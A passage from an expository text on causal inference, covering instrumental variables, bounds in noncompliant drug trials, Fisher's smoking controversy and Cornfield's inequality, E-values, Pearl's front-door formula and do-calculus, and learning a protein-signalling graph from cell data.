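Koopmans and Reiersøl then stated the problem in a form that no longer depended on markets. *The Identification of Structural Characteristics* (1950) defines a structure as one particular set of equations together with one particular distribution for the unmeasured variables, which is roughly what later writers call a structural causal model. A "model" in the paper is the whole set of structures that the investigator is prepared to consider. Koopmans and Reiersøl use these two terms to define observational equivalence and identifiability, and their definitions are still standard. They treat supply and demand and the psychologists' factor analysis as instances of one problem. They also warn that these definitions create a temptation, because a researcher can make almost anything identifiable by choosing a narrow enough model. Scientific honesty, they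 write, requires the restrictions to come from prior knowledge of the subject and perhaps from simplicity, not from a wish for an identifiable answer.

### Weather that moves only the supply curve

*Philip Green Wright, the Identification Problem in Econometrics, and Its Solution* (Stock, 2011) lists several ways researchers in the 1920s had tried to deal with the problem. Some ignored it. Others turned to data on smaller units than whole markets. Moore proposed a new model in which farmers plan their output according to last year's price. This year's quantity is therefore fixed before buyers arrive, and if the shocks are unrelated to one another, a regression of price on quantity recovers the demand curve.

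The solution that lasted appeared in 1928, in an appendix to Philip Wright's book about tariffs on vegetable oils. It uses a third variable that moves one curve and leaves the other alone. Suppose that good growing weather, z, raises supply and is independent of both shocks:

demand: q = −p + u
supply: q = p + z + v.

Now p = (u − v − z)/2 and q = (u + v + z)/2. The covariance of q with z is half the variance of z, the covariance of p with z is minus half of it, and

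cov(q, z) / cov(p, z) = −1,

which is the slope of the demand curve. From one season to the next the weather shifts the supply curve, and the market moves along a demand curve that shifts for other reasons too, but none of them connected with the weather. A variable that does this job is an instrument. The assumption that weather has no place of its own in the demand equation is the exclusion assumption, and it stops Koopmans's prankster, because any mixture of the two equations would bring the weather into the supposed demand curve.

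The supply slope is still unidentified, since a mixture of the two equations can pass for a supply curve as well as before. To find it, a researcher needs an instrument that shifts only demand. Otherwise, once the demand slope is known, an assumption that u and v are uncorrelated is enough. Stock and Trebbi (2003), in *Who Invented IV Regression?*, trace this second route to a 1934 paper on which Philip Wright worked with his son Sewall, a geneticist. (Historians had long disagreed about which of the two wrote the 1928 appendix. Stock and Trebbi compared its word frequencies and grammar with other texts by both men and concluded that it was Philip.)

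In the appendix, *Effects of a duty on price and output* (1928, reprinted in 2025), Wright used two methods to estimate elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in quantity that goes with a 1% change in price, and it equals the slope if p and q are logarithms.

| | Prices and quantities only | With outside factors |
|---|---|---|
| Butter, supply | 1.65 | 1.43 |
| Butter, demand | −0.53 | −0.62 |
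| Flaxseed, supply | 1.88 | 2.39 |
| Flaxseed, demand | −0.81 | −0.80 |

The outside factors are instruments. Wright doesn't say exactly which ones he used, but his examples are the price of a substitute good, which shifts demand, and the yield per acre, which shifts supply. The figure of −0.80 is the average of the estimates from six factors, four of which gave a value between 0 and −1.

The agreement between the columns looks reassuring, but I'd put little weight on it, if only because of how the first method works.

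To estimate the elasticity of supply, Wright selected pairs of successive years in which price and output had moved in the same direction, computed an elasticity from each pair and took the median. For demand, he did the same with pairs in which they had moved in opposite directions. By his own account, the supply estimate requires demand to vary much more than supply, and the demand estimate requires the reverse, so the two conditions can't both hold for one market over the same years. If the shocks in the example above are normally distributed, the method returns slopes of 1 and −1 for every model in the tax table.

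Wright himself was cautious about the numbers because the data included the First World War and the inflation that came with it. He claimed only that there was strong evidence that supply was elastic (above 1) and demand inelastic (between 0 and −1). According to *Instrumental Variables and the Search for Identification* (Angrist and Krueger, 2001), researchers then overlooked the method until others rediscovered it in the 1940s.

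### How far the data can check an instrument

Yield per acre may not be a valid instrument for estimating the demand for flaxseed. Flaxseed is used to make linseed oil, which goes into paint, and farmers buy paint. A drought that ruins the flax harvest may also leave farmers poorer, so that they buy less paint. If so, the weather shifts the demand for flaxseed as well as the supply.

If the demand equation is q = −p + cz + u, where c measures this direct effect, the ratio of covariances becomes (c + 1)/(c − 1). With c = 0.2 the ratio is −1.5, while the true slope is −1, so a modest violation makes the estimate wrong by half. Data on prices, quantities and weather can't reveal the mistake. In the original example, where c is 0, a demand slope of −2 fits the data perfectly if the weather has a direct effect of −0.5 on demand, and any other slope a fits with a direct effect of (1 + a)/2. The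 exclusion assumption selects the model in which the direct effect is zero.

The error is larger when the instrument is weak. If the weather moves supply by only 0.3z, the same violation of 0.2 gives an estimate of −5. Data can at least show how strong an instrument is, because its strength depends on the covariance of p and z. When that covariance is near zero, the estimate is also erratic, because calculating it means dividing by a small, uncertain number.

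Under Koopmans and Reiersøl's general rule, an assumption can fail a test only if it rules out some distributions that the model would otherwise allow. In a linear model, using a single instrument rules out only the distributions in which the instrument doesn't move the price. Adding a second instrument rules out more, because both ratios should then give the same slope. If rainfall gives a slope of −1 and a crop disease gives −3, at least one of the assumptions is wrong (or the demand curve isn't a straight line). Agreement is less informative, since two instruments with the same flaw can give the same wrong slope.

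Background knowledge sometimes provides another test. Angrist and Krueger used American men's quarter of birth as an instrument to estimate how much an extra year of school raises earnings. Children born early in the year started school older, so they had completed less schooling when they reached the legal leaving age. Men born in the first quarter had about a tenth of a year less schooling than the others, and the estimated gain in earnings from one more year was about 10%. College graduates had stayed on well past the leaving age, so the law shouldn't have affected them. If quarter of birth had predicted earnings among graduates, it would have had to affect earnings through something other than the leaving law. Angrist and Krueger found no such relation.

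### Patients who ignore their assignment

So far each curve has been a straight line with the same slope in every season. Without some restriction of this kind, even a perfect instrument may not identify the effect. Abbring and colleagues point out that demand elasticities are not identifiable if unmeasured factors can enter the demand function in any way. Joshua Angrist, Kathryn Graddy and Guido Imbens studied the demand for whiting at New York's Fulton fish market, using weather at sea as the instrument. They show that, under weaker assumptions than linearity, the usual ratio gives a weighted average of slopes, and the weights depend on which parts of the demand curve the price moves along when the weather changes.

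This is easier to see in drug trials, where treatment and outcome can each take just two values. Researchers assign patients at random to a drug or a placebo, but some patients don't take what they are given. Those who do may differ from the rest in ways nobody has measured, so a hidden common cause may affect both whether patients take the drug and how they fare. The random assignment can serve as an instrument because it shares no cause with the outcome, and exclusion holds if it affects the outcome only through the drug.

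In 1997 Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl applied this idea to 337 men from a trial of cholestyramine, a drug that lowers cholesterol. They counted a man as having taken the drug if his consumption was above roughly the midpoint of the observed range, and as improved if his cholesterol fell by at least 28 points.

| | Placebo group | Drug group |
|---|---|---|
| Took the drug, improved | 0% | 47.3% |
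| Took the drug, did not improve | 0% | 13.9% |
| Did not take it, improved | 8.1% | 7.3% |
| Did not take it, did not improve | 91.9% | 31.5% |

Balke and Pearl's method sorts patients by how they would respond to assignment and to the drug. There are four possible responses to assignment: compliers take the drug only if assigned to it, never-takers refuse it either way, always-takers take it either way, and defiers do the opposite of what they are told. There are also four possible responses to the drug: a patient may improve only with it, only without it, in both cases or in neither. This makes 16 combinations. The average effect depends only on the share of patients in each combination, however complicated the hidden causes are.

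Randomization makes these shares the same in both groups, and every percentage in the table is a sum of some of them. The 7.3%, for example, consists of never-takers and defiers who improve without the drug. Balke and Pearl used linear programming, which maximizes or minimizes a sum under linear constraints, to find the largest and smallest average effects among all sets of 16 shares that match the table. Each such set is a causal model that fits the data, so the bounds are sharp.

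The calculation for cholestyramine can be done by hand. Nobody in the placebo group took the drug, so there were no always-takers or defiers. If no one took it, 8.1% of patients would improve. If everyone took it, the 47.3% who took it and improved would still improve, and the 13.9% who took it and didn't improve still wouldn't. The remaining 38.8% are never-takers, and the trial doesn't show how they would respond to the drug. Between 47.3% and 86.1% of all patients would therefore improve, so on average the drug increases improvement by between 39.2 and 78.0 percentage points.

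These bounds show that the drug works on average, and they are much narrower than the 100-point interval that remains without an instrument. The same method can be far less informative. In a trial of vitamin A supplements in Indonesian villages, 0.64% of the children in the control villages died, against 0.38% in the villages where supplements were offered. But about 20% of the children in the second group never received them, so the bounds on the supplements' effect run from a 0.5-percentage-point reduction in the risk of death to a 19.5-point increase. The effect could reach the upper end only if the supplements would have killed nearly every child who missed out on them. That is medically implausible, but the trial data alone don't exclude it.

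### The effect among compliers

Imbens and Angrist had shown in 1994 that a narrower quantity, the average effect among compliers, can be calculated exactly if there are no defiers. Assignment then changes the behaviour of compliers only, so any difference in outcomes between the two groups must come from compliers. In the cholestyramine trial, 54.6% of the drug group improved and 8.1% of the placebo group, a difference of 46.5 points. Compliers made up 61.2% of the patients, so the average effect among them was 46.5/0.612, or about 76 points.

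This is the same ratio that gave the slope of the demand curve, interpreted differently. It would be the effect for everybody if the never-takers responded like the compliers, but they seem to have been a different kind of patient. About 19% of them improved without the drug, while the figures imply that only about 1% of the compliers would have. A doctor still has only the bounds for the drug's effect on the never-takers.

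When people in the control group can get the treatment elsewhere, researchers have to assume that there are no defiers, and the ratio can mislead if there are some. Suppose half of the patients are compliers, whose chance of recovery the drug raises by 20 points, and a fifth are defiers, for whom it raises the chance by 50 points. Assignment to the drug then adds 10 points to the overall recovery rate through the compliers and removes 10 points through the defiers, who skip the drug when assigned to it, so the ratio is zero even though the drug helps both groups.

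With a two-valued treatment, data can also contradict the exclusion assumption. In the cholestyramine trial, the never-takers who improved are among the people who would improve without the drug, so their share cannot exceed the share of all such people, estimated at 8.1% from the placebo group. Their share in the drug group was 7.3%, just below that limit. A share of 12% in a large trial would have shown that something was wrong. Florian Gunsilius proved in 2021 that no such test exists for a continuous treatment, such as a price, without further assumptions.

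The test can miss violations of the assumptions, including a possible one in the cholestyramine data. A man who took a third of his doses is recorded as not having taken the drug, but a third of the doses may well lower cholesterol. Assignment would then have affected his outcome in a way the recorded treatment doesn't capture, which violates exclusion even though the randomization was perfect.

### Instruments in published research

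Outside randomized trials, researchers usually defend an instrument with an argument, which later evidence can weaken. Angrist and Krueger wrote that a person's birth date is probably unrelated to ability, motivation or family connections. In 2013 Kasey Buckles and Daniel Hungerman reported that American women who give birth in winter are more likely to be teenagers and unmarried. Since quarter of birth changes schooling by only a tenth of a year, even small differences in family background could distort the estimate considerably.

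In 2024, Apoorva Lal and colleagues replicated 67 articles that used instruments, all from three leading political science journals. They found that authors often overstated the strength of their instruments and understated the uncertainty of their results. In most of the studies, the instrumental estimate was larger than the one from ordinary regression. Among studies whose instruments did not come from experiments, the gap tended to be wider when the instrument was weaker. Small violations of exclusion would produce this pattern, as the estimate of −5 in the weather example shows. Selective publication might also contribute, because an imprecise estimate has to be large to reach statistical significance.

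Weather has proved a less reliable instrument than Wright's example suggests. Jonathan Mellon reviewed nearly 300 studies for *Rain, Rain, Go Away* (2024) and found 194 variables that researchers had linked to the weather. Each is a route by which the weather might affect an outcome without passing through the cause under study. Many probably don't matter for a given outcome, but Mellon calculated that a good number are strong enough to overturn published results.

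## Smoking and lung cancer: ruling out a hidden common cause

Doctors who suspected in the 1950s that cigarettes cause lung cancer had neither a randomized trial nor a convincing instrument, so they relied on surveys. Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill questioned about 1,500 lung cancer patients in British hospitals and a similar number of other patients. Cigarette smokers, especially heavy smokers, were more common among those with cancer. Doll and Hill then followed some 40,000 British doctors. Burney (1959), the US Surgeon General, cited yearly lung cancer death rates of 7 per 100,000 for non-smokers, 47 for light smokers, 86 for moderate smokers and 166 for heavy smokers.

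Ronald Fisher, who had made randomization a standard part of experiments, accepted that smoking and lung cancer were associated but not that smoking caused the cancer. He wrote in *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics* (1958) that if A and B go together, A may cause B, B may cause A, or something else may cause both. As an example of the second possibility, the slight chronic inflammation that precedes lung cancer might make people reach for a cigarette. Fisher thought a common cause was more likely, and the obvious candidate was the genotype, a person's inherited genetic make-up. Strains of mice that differ genetically also differ in how often they get cancer, so the same might be true of smokers and non-smokers. Randomly assigning people to smoke or not would have ruled out both alternatives, but nobody could force a thousand teenagers to smoke thirty cigarettes a day and forbid a thousand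 others to smoke.

Fisher had evidence that genes influence smoking. In *Lung Cancer and Cigarettes* (1958), he reported that among German men, 12 of 51 pairs of identical twins had distinctly different smoking habits, compared with 16 of 31 non-identical pairs. Critics replied that identical twins may simply copy each other. Fisher answered with data on female twins in a later letter, reprinted in *Smoking. The Cancer Controversy* (1959). Of 27 identical pairs separated at or soon after birth, 23 had similar habits, about the same proportion as among pairs who grew up together (21 of 26).

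### A gene that fits the surveys

Some round numbers show why the surveys could not refute Fisher. Suppose half of all adults smoke, and 0.9% of smokers and 0.1% of non-smokers develop lung cancer over some period. If smoking causes the whole difference, a population that had never smoked would have a rate of 0.1% instead of 0.5%.

Now suppose that smoking has no effect on lung cancer. Suppose also that 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers carry a gene that gives them a 1% chance of the disease, and that people without the gene never get it. The rates are again 0.9% for smokers and 0.1% for non-smokers, but in this model the rate in a population without tobacco would still be 0.5%. More surveys of the same kind would have measured the first two rates more precisely, but could not have shown which model was right.

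Neither the difference in risk between heavy and light smokers nor the lower death rate among people who had quit ruled out a common cause. Fisher said these findings restated the association that needed explaining. A gene that promoted both smoking and lung cancer might come in stronger and weaker versions, and people with a weaker version might smoke less, find it easier to stop, and be less likely to develop the disease.

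Some of Fisher's other arguments were much worse. Doll and Hill had found that the cancer patients were less likely to inhale than the others, and Fisher suggested that anyone who believed the surveys should believe that inhaling protects the lungs. He also pointed out that lung cancer was rising faster in men than in women, although smoking had increased far more among women. This comparison ignored the decades that lung cancer takes to develop. Among American women, lung cancer deaths kept climbing long after they had taken up cigarettes, and overtook their breast cancer deaths in 1987. Genes can't explain a change that fast, as Fisher conceded. In *When Genius Errs*, Stolley (1991) reviewed Fisher's work on smoking and found the analysis flawed.

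### Cornfield's inequality

In the example above, the gene is exactly nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, and the smokers' risk of lung cancer is also nine times as high. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues proved that a gene less than nine times as common among smokers could not account for the whole difference in risk.

Let p₁ be the share of smokers who carry the gene and p₀ the share of non-smokers who do. Carriers have a risk r₁ of lung cancer and other people a lower risk r₀. If smoking has no effect, then

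smokers' risk = r₀ + p₁(r₁ − r₀)
non-smokers' risk = r₀ + p₀(r₁ − r₀).

Suppose a gene raises the risk of lung cancer and smoking does not. If only carriers get the disease, the ratio of smokers' risk to non-smokers' risk equals the ratio of the shares who carry the gene. If non-carriers can get it too, this baseline risk adds the same amount to both groups' risks and pulls their ratio towards 1. A gene that fully explains a ninefold risk must therefore be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. This is impossible if more than a ninth of non-smokers carry it, because more than 100% of smokers would have to be carriers.

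Smokers' risk cannot exceed r₁, and non-smokers' risk cannot be lower than r₀, so the gene must also multiply the risk of cancer at least ninefold. If it multiplied the risk by 20, at most 6.4% of non-smokers could carry it, even if every smoker did. *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality* (Zwahlen, 2009) reports that heavy smokers' risk was about 60 times that of non-smokers. For a gene to explain that ratio, at most one non-smoker in 60 could carry it.

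Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues concluded in *Smoking and lung cancer* (1959, reprinted in 2009) that the excess risk was too large to come from an indirect association with some other agent. *Semiparametric sensitivity analysis* (2021) quotes their statement that "No such agent has been found or suggested". The inequality alone doesn't exclude a gene of the required strength, but Fisher's twin data fell far short of establishing one, because they showed only that genes influence smoking, not how strongly any of those genes was associated with cancer.

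Their review also addressed objections unrelated to genes. Joseph Berkson, a physician and statistician, had suggested that the people who joined the long-term studies were an unusual selection, and that this made the smokers' health look worse. Zwahlen explains that such a bias should have faded during follow-up, but the association between smoking and lung cancer grew stronger.

For weaker associations, the inequality rules out much less. In a large American study by Cuyler Hammond and Daniel Horn, smokers died of coronary artery disease at 1.7 times the rate of non-smokers. Another survey found bad temper 2.6 times as common among smokers, as Ding and VanderWeele point out in *Generalized Cornfield conditions for the risk difference* (2014). Bad temper's link with smoking is therefore strong enough to pass Cornfield's test for a possible explanation of the heart deaths.

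### E-values and their critics

Cornfield's argument was an early example of sensitivity analysis, which measures how badly an assumption would have to fail to change a conclusion. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) calls the argument arguably the most successful application of the method. The original version assumed a single hidden cause with two values and covered only what it would take to explain the whole association.

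Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, removed these restrictions. Suppose a hidden cause is a times as common among smokers as among non-smokers and multiplies the risk of cancer by b. If it has more than two values, a and b are the largest such ratios. The hidden cause can then inflate the risk ratio by a factor of at most

ab / (a + b − 1).

Setting a equal to b, and this factor equal to the observed risk ratio RR, gives

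E = RR + √(RR(RR − 1)).

VanderWeele and Ding named this number the E-value in *Sensitivity analysis in observational research*. It is the smallest strength that would let a hidden cause explain the whole association if its links to smoking and to lung cancer were equally strong. In Hammond and Horn's study, the risk ratio for lung cancer was 10.73, so the E-value is 20.95. If one link is weaker than this, the other must be stronger. For example, a gene 12 times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers would need to multiply the risk of lung cancer by 93.

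The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) discusses the objection that an E-value is only a transformation of the risk ratio. The objection is fair, since a risk ratio of 1.5 always gives an E-value of 2.37, whatever the subject. Whether 2.37 is reassuring depends on how strong the unmeasured causes in that field are likely to be, which the formula does not take into account. A hidden cause with many levels may exceed the threshold fairly easily, because a and b compare its most extreme levels.

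Researchers often skip this judgement. Blum, Tan and Ioannidis (2020), in *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies*, looked at 87 papers that reported 516 E-values. Only 14 of the papers concluded that hidden common causes probably threatened any of their main results. The median E-value was 1.88 where researchers considered such causes a likely problem and 1.82 where they did not, so E-values seem to have had little influence on their conclusions. VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, accept that people misuse E-values but consider the usual alternative worse. In a comparison group of 69 papers without E-values, 52 did not discuss hidden common causes at all.

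### Twins, receptor genes and people who quit

Twin studies later tested Fisher's theory more directly. Identical twins have the same genotype, so if genes explained the whole association, a smoker should have the same risk as an identical twin who never smoked. Jacob Hjelmborg and colleagues tested this in 2017 with the records of about 115,000 Nordic twins, 1,508 of whom developed lung cancer during a median follow-up of 28.5 years. In identical pairs where only one twin had ever smoked, the smoker's rate of lung cancer was 5.4 times the other twin's (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 14.0). In non-identical pairs, it was 5.0 times. If shared genes had produced much of the association, the ratio should have been clearly lower in identical pairs than in non-identical pairs.

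The twin comparison excludes the common cause that Fisher proposed, except as a minor contributor. It can't exclude causes that differ between twins. For example, one twin may have taken a job that involved both more smoking and more exposure to asbestos.

Geneticists later found a gene region of the kind he had in mind. In 2008 three teams reported that variants on chromosome 15, among genes for the receptors that nicotine acts on, were more common in lung cancer patients than in other people. Each copy raised the odds of lung cancer by about 30%. One of the teams also found that smokers with the variant smoked roughly one more cigarette a day for each copy they carried.

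This is far too weak to rescue Fisher's explanation. Two copies multiply the risk by about 1.7, and by Ding and VanderWeele's formula such a gene cannot inflate the risk ratio by more than that, however common it is among smokers. A ratio of 10.7 would still be at least 6.3. In 2010 Thérèse Truong and colleagues pooled 21 studies and found no association between the variants and lung cancer among people who had never smoked. The variants therefore seem to act mainly through smoking, which makes them closer to an instrument for its effect than to a rival explanation. (One more cigarette a day seems too little to raise the risk by 30%, but carriers may also inhale more from each cigarette.)

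Studies of people who quit smoking have had mixed results, depending on their design. In 2000 Richard Peto and colleagues estimated a British man's risk of dying of lung cancer by age 75 at 16% if he kept smoking. For men who stopped at 60, 50, 40 and 30, the estimates were 10%, 6%, 3% and 2%. These men chose for themselves whether to quit, so Fisher's objection still applies in principle.

Trials that randomly assign smokers to receive help with quitting avoid the problem of a hidden common cause, but they have been too small to settle the question for lung cancer. A trial among 1,445 male British civil servants found 11% less lung cancer after 20 years in the group that received advice to stop, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The North American Lung Health Study enrolled 5,887 smokers with mild lung damage and offered some of them an intensive programme. After five years,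 22% of that group had quit for good, compared with 5% of the others. After 14.5 years, the group offered the programme had a lower death rate from all causes, at 8.8 per 1,000 people a year against 10.4, but the difference for lung cancer alone was not statistically significant. This is not very surprising, since the programme changed the behaviour of only about one smoker in six.

No single study has ruled out a common cause the way Fisher's impossible experiment would have. The case against one is still overwhelming, because a hidden common cause would have to satisfy Cornfield's inequality, differ between identical twins, and spread through the population a few decades after cigarettes did.

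### Adjusting for measured common causes

Cornfield's method limits how much of an association an unknown common cause could explain. With a causal graph, researchers can sometimes calculate an effect exactly, most simply when they have measured all the common causes. They have to supply the graph from background knowledge or from a separate attempt to learn it.

Suppose somebody had identified the gene in the round-number example and tested everyone for it. Among carriers, smokers and non-smokers both have a 1% risk of cancer, and among everyone else both have none. Averaging over the whole population, half of which carries the gene, gives a rate of 0.5% whether everyone smokes or nobody does. The general formula, for a set Z of measured variables, is

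P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z).

The adjustment formula weights genotypes by their frequency in the whole population, while ordinary conditioning, P(y | x), weights them by their frequency among smokers. Changing the weights can reverse the sign of an association. In a toy example from Sood and Shah, diabetics on higher doses of insulin have higher blood sugar, although within each type of diabetes a higher dose goes with lower blood sugar. The type of diabetes affects both the dose and the response.

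Z must be chosen carefully, because adjusting for more variables is not always better. A back-door path is a path from X that starts with an arrow pointing into X, such as smoking ← gene → cancer. The formula is valid if Z blocks every back-door path from X to Y and contains nothing that X affects. A variable in Z blocks a path if it is a common cause or a link in a chain on that path. A common effect blocks the path as long as neither it nor anything it influences is in Z. Adjusting for either removes this block. For example, suppose two unrelated illnesses both send people to hospital. Among hospital patients, someone without one illness is more likely to have the other, so a study of patients alone would find a negative association between them.

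### The front door: an effect computed through tar

Nobody in the 1950s could adjust for an unidentified gene. In 1995 Judea Pearl showed that with the right graph it isn't always necessary. Pearl's example assumes that smoking leaves tar in the lungs, that tar causes cancer, that smoking affects cancer in no other way, and that a hidden gene affects smoking and cancer but not tar:

smoking → tar → cancer, with smoking ← gene → cancer.

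Here are some invented data for a population in which half the people smoke. The cancer rates are unrealistically high to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Share with tar | Cancer rate without tar | Cancer rate with tar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Smokers | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Among smokers, the overall cancer rate is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58. Among non-smokers, it is 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.12. The observed gap is 0.46, and some unknown part of it comes from the gene.

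The calculation splits the effect of smoking on cancer into two steps, from smoking to tar and from tar to cancer. The only back-door path from smoking to tar runs through the gene and cancer, and it is blocked at cancer because cancer is a common effect of the gene and tar. The observed difference in tar is therefore causal, so smoking raises the chance of having tar from 0.1 to 0.9.

For the effect of tar on cancer there is an open back-door path, tar ← smoking ← gene → cancer, but adjusting for smoking blocks it. Half of the population smokes, so

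P(cancer | do(tar)) = 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.45
P(cancer | do(no tar)) = 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.25.

Putting the steps together, the cancer rate would be 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.43 if everyone smoked and 0.1 × 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.27 if nobody did. The causal gap is 0.16, about a third of the observed gap, although nobody has measured the gene or knows how strong it is. In symbols, with t for tar and x′ running over both smoking habits, the front-door formula is

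P(y | do(x)) = Σ_t P(t | x) Σ_x′ P(y | x′, t) P(x′).

Adjusting for tar in the ordinary way would have given a badly wrong answer. At either level of tar, smokers have a cancer rate 0.30 higher than non-smokers. According to the graph, all of that difference comes from the gene.

### What the tar graph assumes

The answer of 0.16 depends on the front-door graph, and the data cannot test that graph. It can reproduce any table of smoking, tar and cancer if the hidden gene is a perfect copy of the smoking habit. Other graphs fit the same numbers and give different effects.

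| Graph | Effect of smoking on the cancer rate |
|---|---|
| A gene affects smoking and cancer; smoking acts only through tar | 0.16 |
| No gene; smoking acts through tar and also directly | 0.46 |
| A hidden cause produces smoking, tar and cancer, which don't affect one another | 0 |

The front-door graph is probably wrong for real smoking. Its most doubtful assumption is that smoking causes cancer only through tar. Tobacco smoke also contains gases that can cause cancer, such as formaldehyde, and these don't have to leave deposits. The formula would count any such direct effect as the gene's, so its estimate of smoking's total effect would be wrong.

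The assumption that all common causes of tar and cancer act through smoking is also doubtful. Fisher noted that town dwellers had considerably more lung cancer than country dwellers who smoked the same amount. If dirty air leaves deposits in the lungs and also causes cancer by other routes, it opens a back-door path between tar and cancer that adjusting for smoking doesn't block. A gene that makes the lungs slow to clear themselves would do the same. A yes-or-no measure of tar also hides differences in dose, a problem that already affected the cholestyramine trial.

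Wu and Robeva (2026), in *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion*, examined which assumptions the formula needs. They found graphs in which the formula gives the right answer even though tar has back-door paths that Pearl's original conditions forbid. But they also proved that the measured intermediate variables must intercept every directed path from the cause to the effect. If they miss one, the formula fails for some distributions. Unfortunately, this condition looks the least likely to hold for smoking.

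### The rules of do-calculus

Adjustment and the front door are formulas, each for a different kind of graph. Pearl also gave three general rules, called the do-calculus, for turning an expression with do( ) into one without it. In the rules, x, y, z and w stand for values of separate variables or sets of variables. Two variables are "separate given" some others if those others block every path between them.

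1. **Dropping an observation.** P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w) if Y and Z are separate given X and W after deleting all arrows into X.
2. **Exchanging an action for an observation.** P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w) if Y and Z are separate given X and W after deleting all arrows into X and all arrows out of Z.
3. **Dropping an action.** P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w) if Y and Z are separate given X and W after deleting all arrows into X, and also the arrows into every part of Z that has no effect, direct or indirect, on W.

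The front-door calculation used these rules informally. Rule 2 justifies replacing P(tar | do(smoking)) with P(tar | smoking), because once the arrow from smoking to tar is deleted, the only path between them runs through the gene and cancer, and cancer blocks it. Rule 3 gives P(smoking | do(tar)) = P(smoking), because tar doesn't affect smoking, so the second step used the ordinary shares of smokers and non-smokers as weights.

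The rules can't always remove the do( ). The simplest graph where they fail has an arrow from X to Y and a hidden common cause of both. Under this graph, the answer for the 80% table could be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.9. Wu and Robeva show a slightly larger example, Z → X → Y with a hidden common cause of X and Y. Z is an instrument here, but without an assumption such as linearity it gives only bounds on the effect of X on Y.

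In 2002 Jin Tian and Pearl found a test for whether the effect of one variable X on all the others is identifiable. Two measured variables have a link between them if they share a hidden cause. The effect is identifiable unless a chain of one or more links connects X to a variable that X directly affects. In the tar graph, the only link is between smoking and cancer, and smoking directly affects only tar, so its effect is identifiable. If the gene also affected tar, there would be a link between smoking and tar, and the effect would not be identifiable.

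In 2006, two teams, Ilya Shpitser with Pearl and Yimin Huang with Marco Valtorta, proved that the rules are complete for a known graph and a known observational distribution. If an effect is identifiable, some sequence of the three rules and ordinary probability calculations will find a formula for it. If no sequence works, two models exist with the same graph and the same observational distribution but different effects. A computer can therefore decide any such case, and Bynum, Ranganath and Cho (2026), in *Computational Identifiability*, list complete algorithms for several related problems, including some kinds of counterfactual. They also stress that much remains open. The algorithms don't use assumptions such as linearity or monotonicity, which can make an otherwise unidentifiable effect identifiable, and they don't show whether a small sample is enough to estimate it.

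### Several surveys at once

Researchers often have several partial data sets instead of one complete one. Later work extended the completeness results to certain combinations of experiments, but *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability* (Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash, 2026) proves that they don't hold for every combination.

Their counterexample needs no experiments at all. A hidden cause affects X and Z, X affects W, and Z affects T:

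W ← X ← hidden cause → Z → T.

One survey measured X and Z together, another measured X and T, and a third measured Z and W. We want to find the joint distribution of W and T, but no survey has recorded both for the same people.

When all four variables have two values, correlations multiply along the chain from W through X and Z to T. The correlation of W and T is therefore

corr(X, T) × corr(Z, W) / corr(X, Z).

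If the three surveys give correlations of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 in that order, the answer is 0.05. If X and Z are uncorrelated, the formula becomes 0/0, but the answer is still determined because W and T must then be independent. So all models that fit the three surveys agree on the joint distribution of W and T, which makes it identifiable.

The rules of do-calculus and probability can only produce formulas built from addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Kivva and colleagues prove that no single formula of this kind gives the right value in every model, including those where X and Z are uncorrelated. Do-calculus therefore cannot derive the answer, even though the data determine it.

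In this example, a person can easily avoid the problem by treating the uncorrelated case separately. The 2006 results still hold, since they concern a single complete observational distribution. But someone who combines several partial surveys can no longer take the failure of the rules as proof that the data don't determine the answer.

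## A network of signalling proteins: how many experiments fix the causal graph?

The do-calculus starts from a given causal graph. For smoking, researchers could draw a plausible one from background knowledge. Cell biologists often can't, because dozens of molecules affect one another and the graph is what they want to find out.

When a signal reaches an immune cell, molecules in the cell relay it, often by attaching a phosphate group to the next protein in line. Sachs and colleagues (2005), in *Causal Protein-Signaling Networks Derived from Multiparameter Single-Cell Data*, measured nine such proteins and two related fats in human T cells, a kind of white blood cell. They marked the molecules with fluorescent antibodies and used a flow cytometer to record the amounts of all 11 in each cell, so every cell was a separate observation.

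The experiments covered nine conditions. Two stimulated the cells in a general way, and each of the other seven used a chemical with a more specific target.

| Chemical | Known action |
|---|---|
| β2cAMP | Activates PKA |
| PMA | Activates PKC |
| G06976 | Inhibits PKC |
| U0126 | Inhibits Mek |
| Akt inhibitor | Inhibits Akt |
| Psitectorigenin | Inhibits production of PIP2 |
| LY294002 | Inhibits PI3K, an unmeasured enzyme that helps to activate Akt |

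An algorithm then searched for graphs with few arrows that predicted the 5,400 measured cells well. Sachs and colleagues averaged 500 of the best graphs and kept the 17 arrows that appeared in at least 85% of them. Fifteen were textbook connections, and earlier papers had reported the other two. One of the 17, between PLC-γ and PIP3, pointed the wrong way, and three textbook arrows were missing.

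One of the two less familiar arrows ran from Erk to Akt. None of the chemicals targeted Erk, so the arrow predicted the effect of an intervention the team had not yet made. When the team suppressed one form of Erk with small interfering RNA, Akt phosphorylation fell. PKA, which is correlated with Erk but not downstream of it in the graph, showed no significant change.

When the algorithm ran on 1,200 cells without interventional data, it found only ten links and could not determine the direction of any of them. A larger sample would probably have revealed more links, but for a mathematical reason it might not have revealed their directions.

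### Same links, same colliders

The Markov condition links a causal graph to the independences in the data. Under it, each variable is independent of every other variable it does not affect, given its direct causes. A structural causal model satisfies the condition if its arrows form no loops and its noise terms are independent of one another, which rules out hidden common causes.

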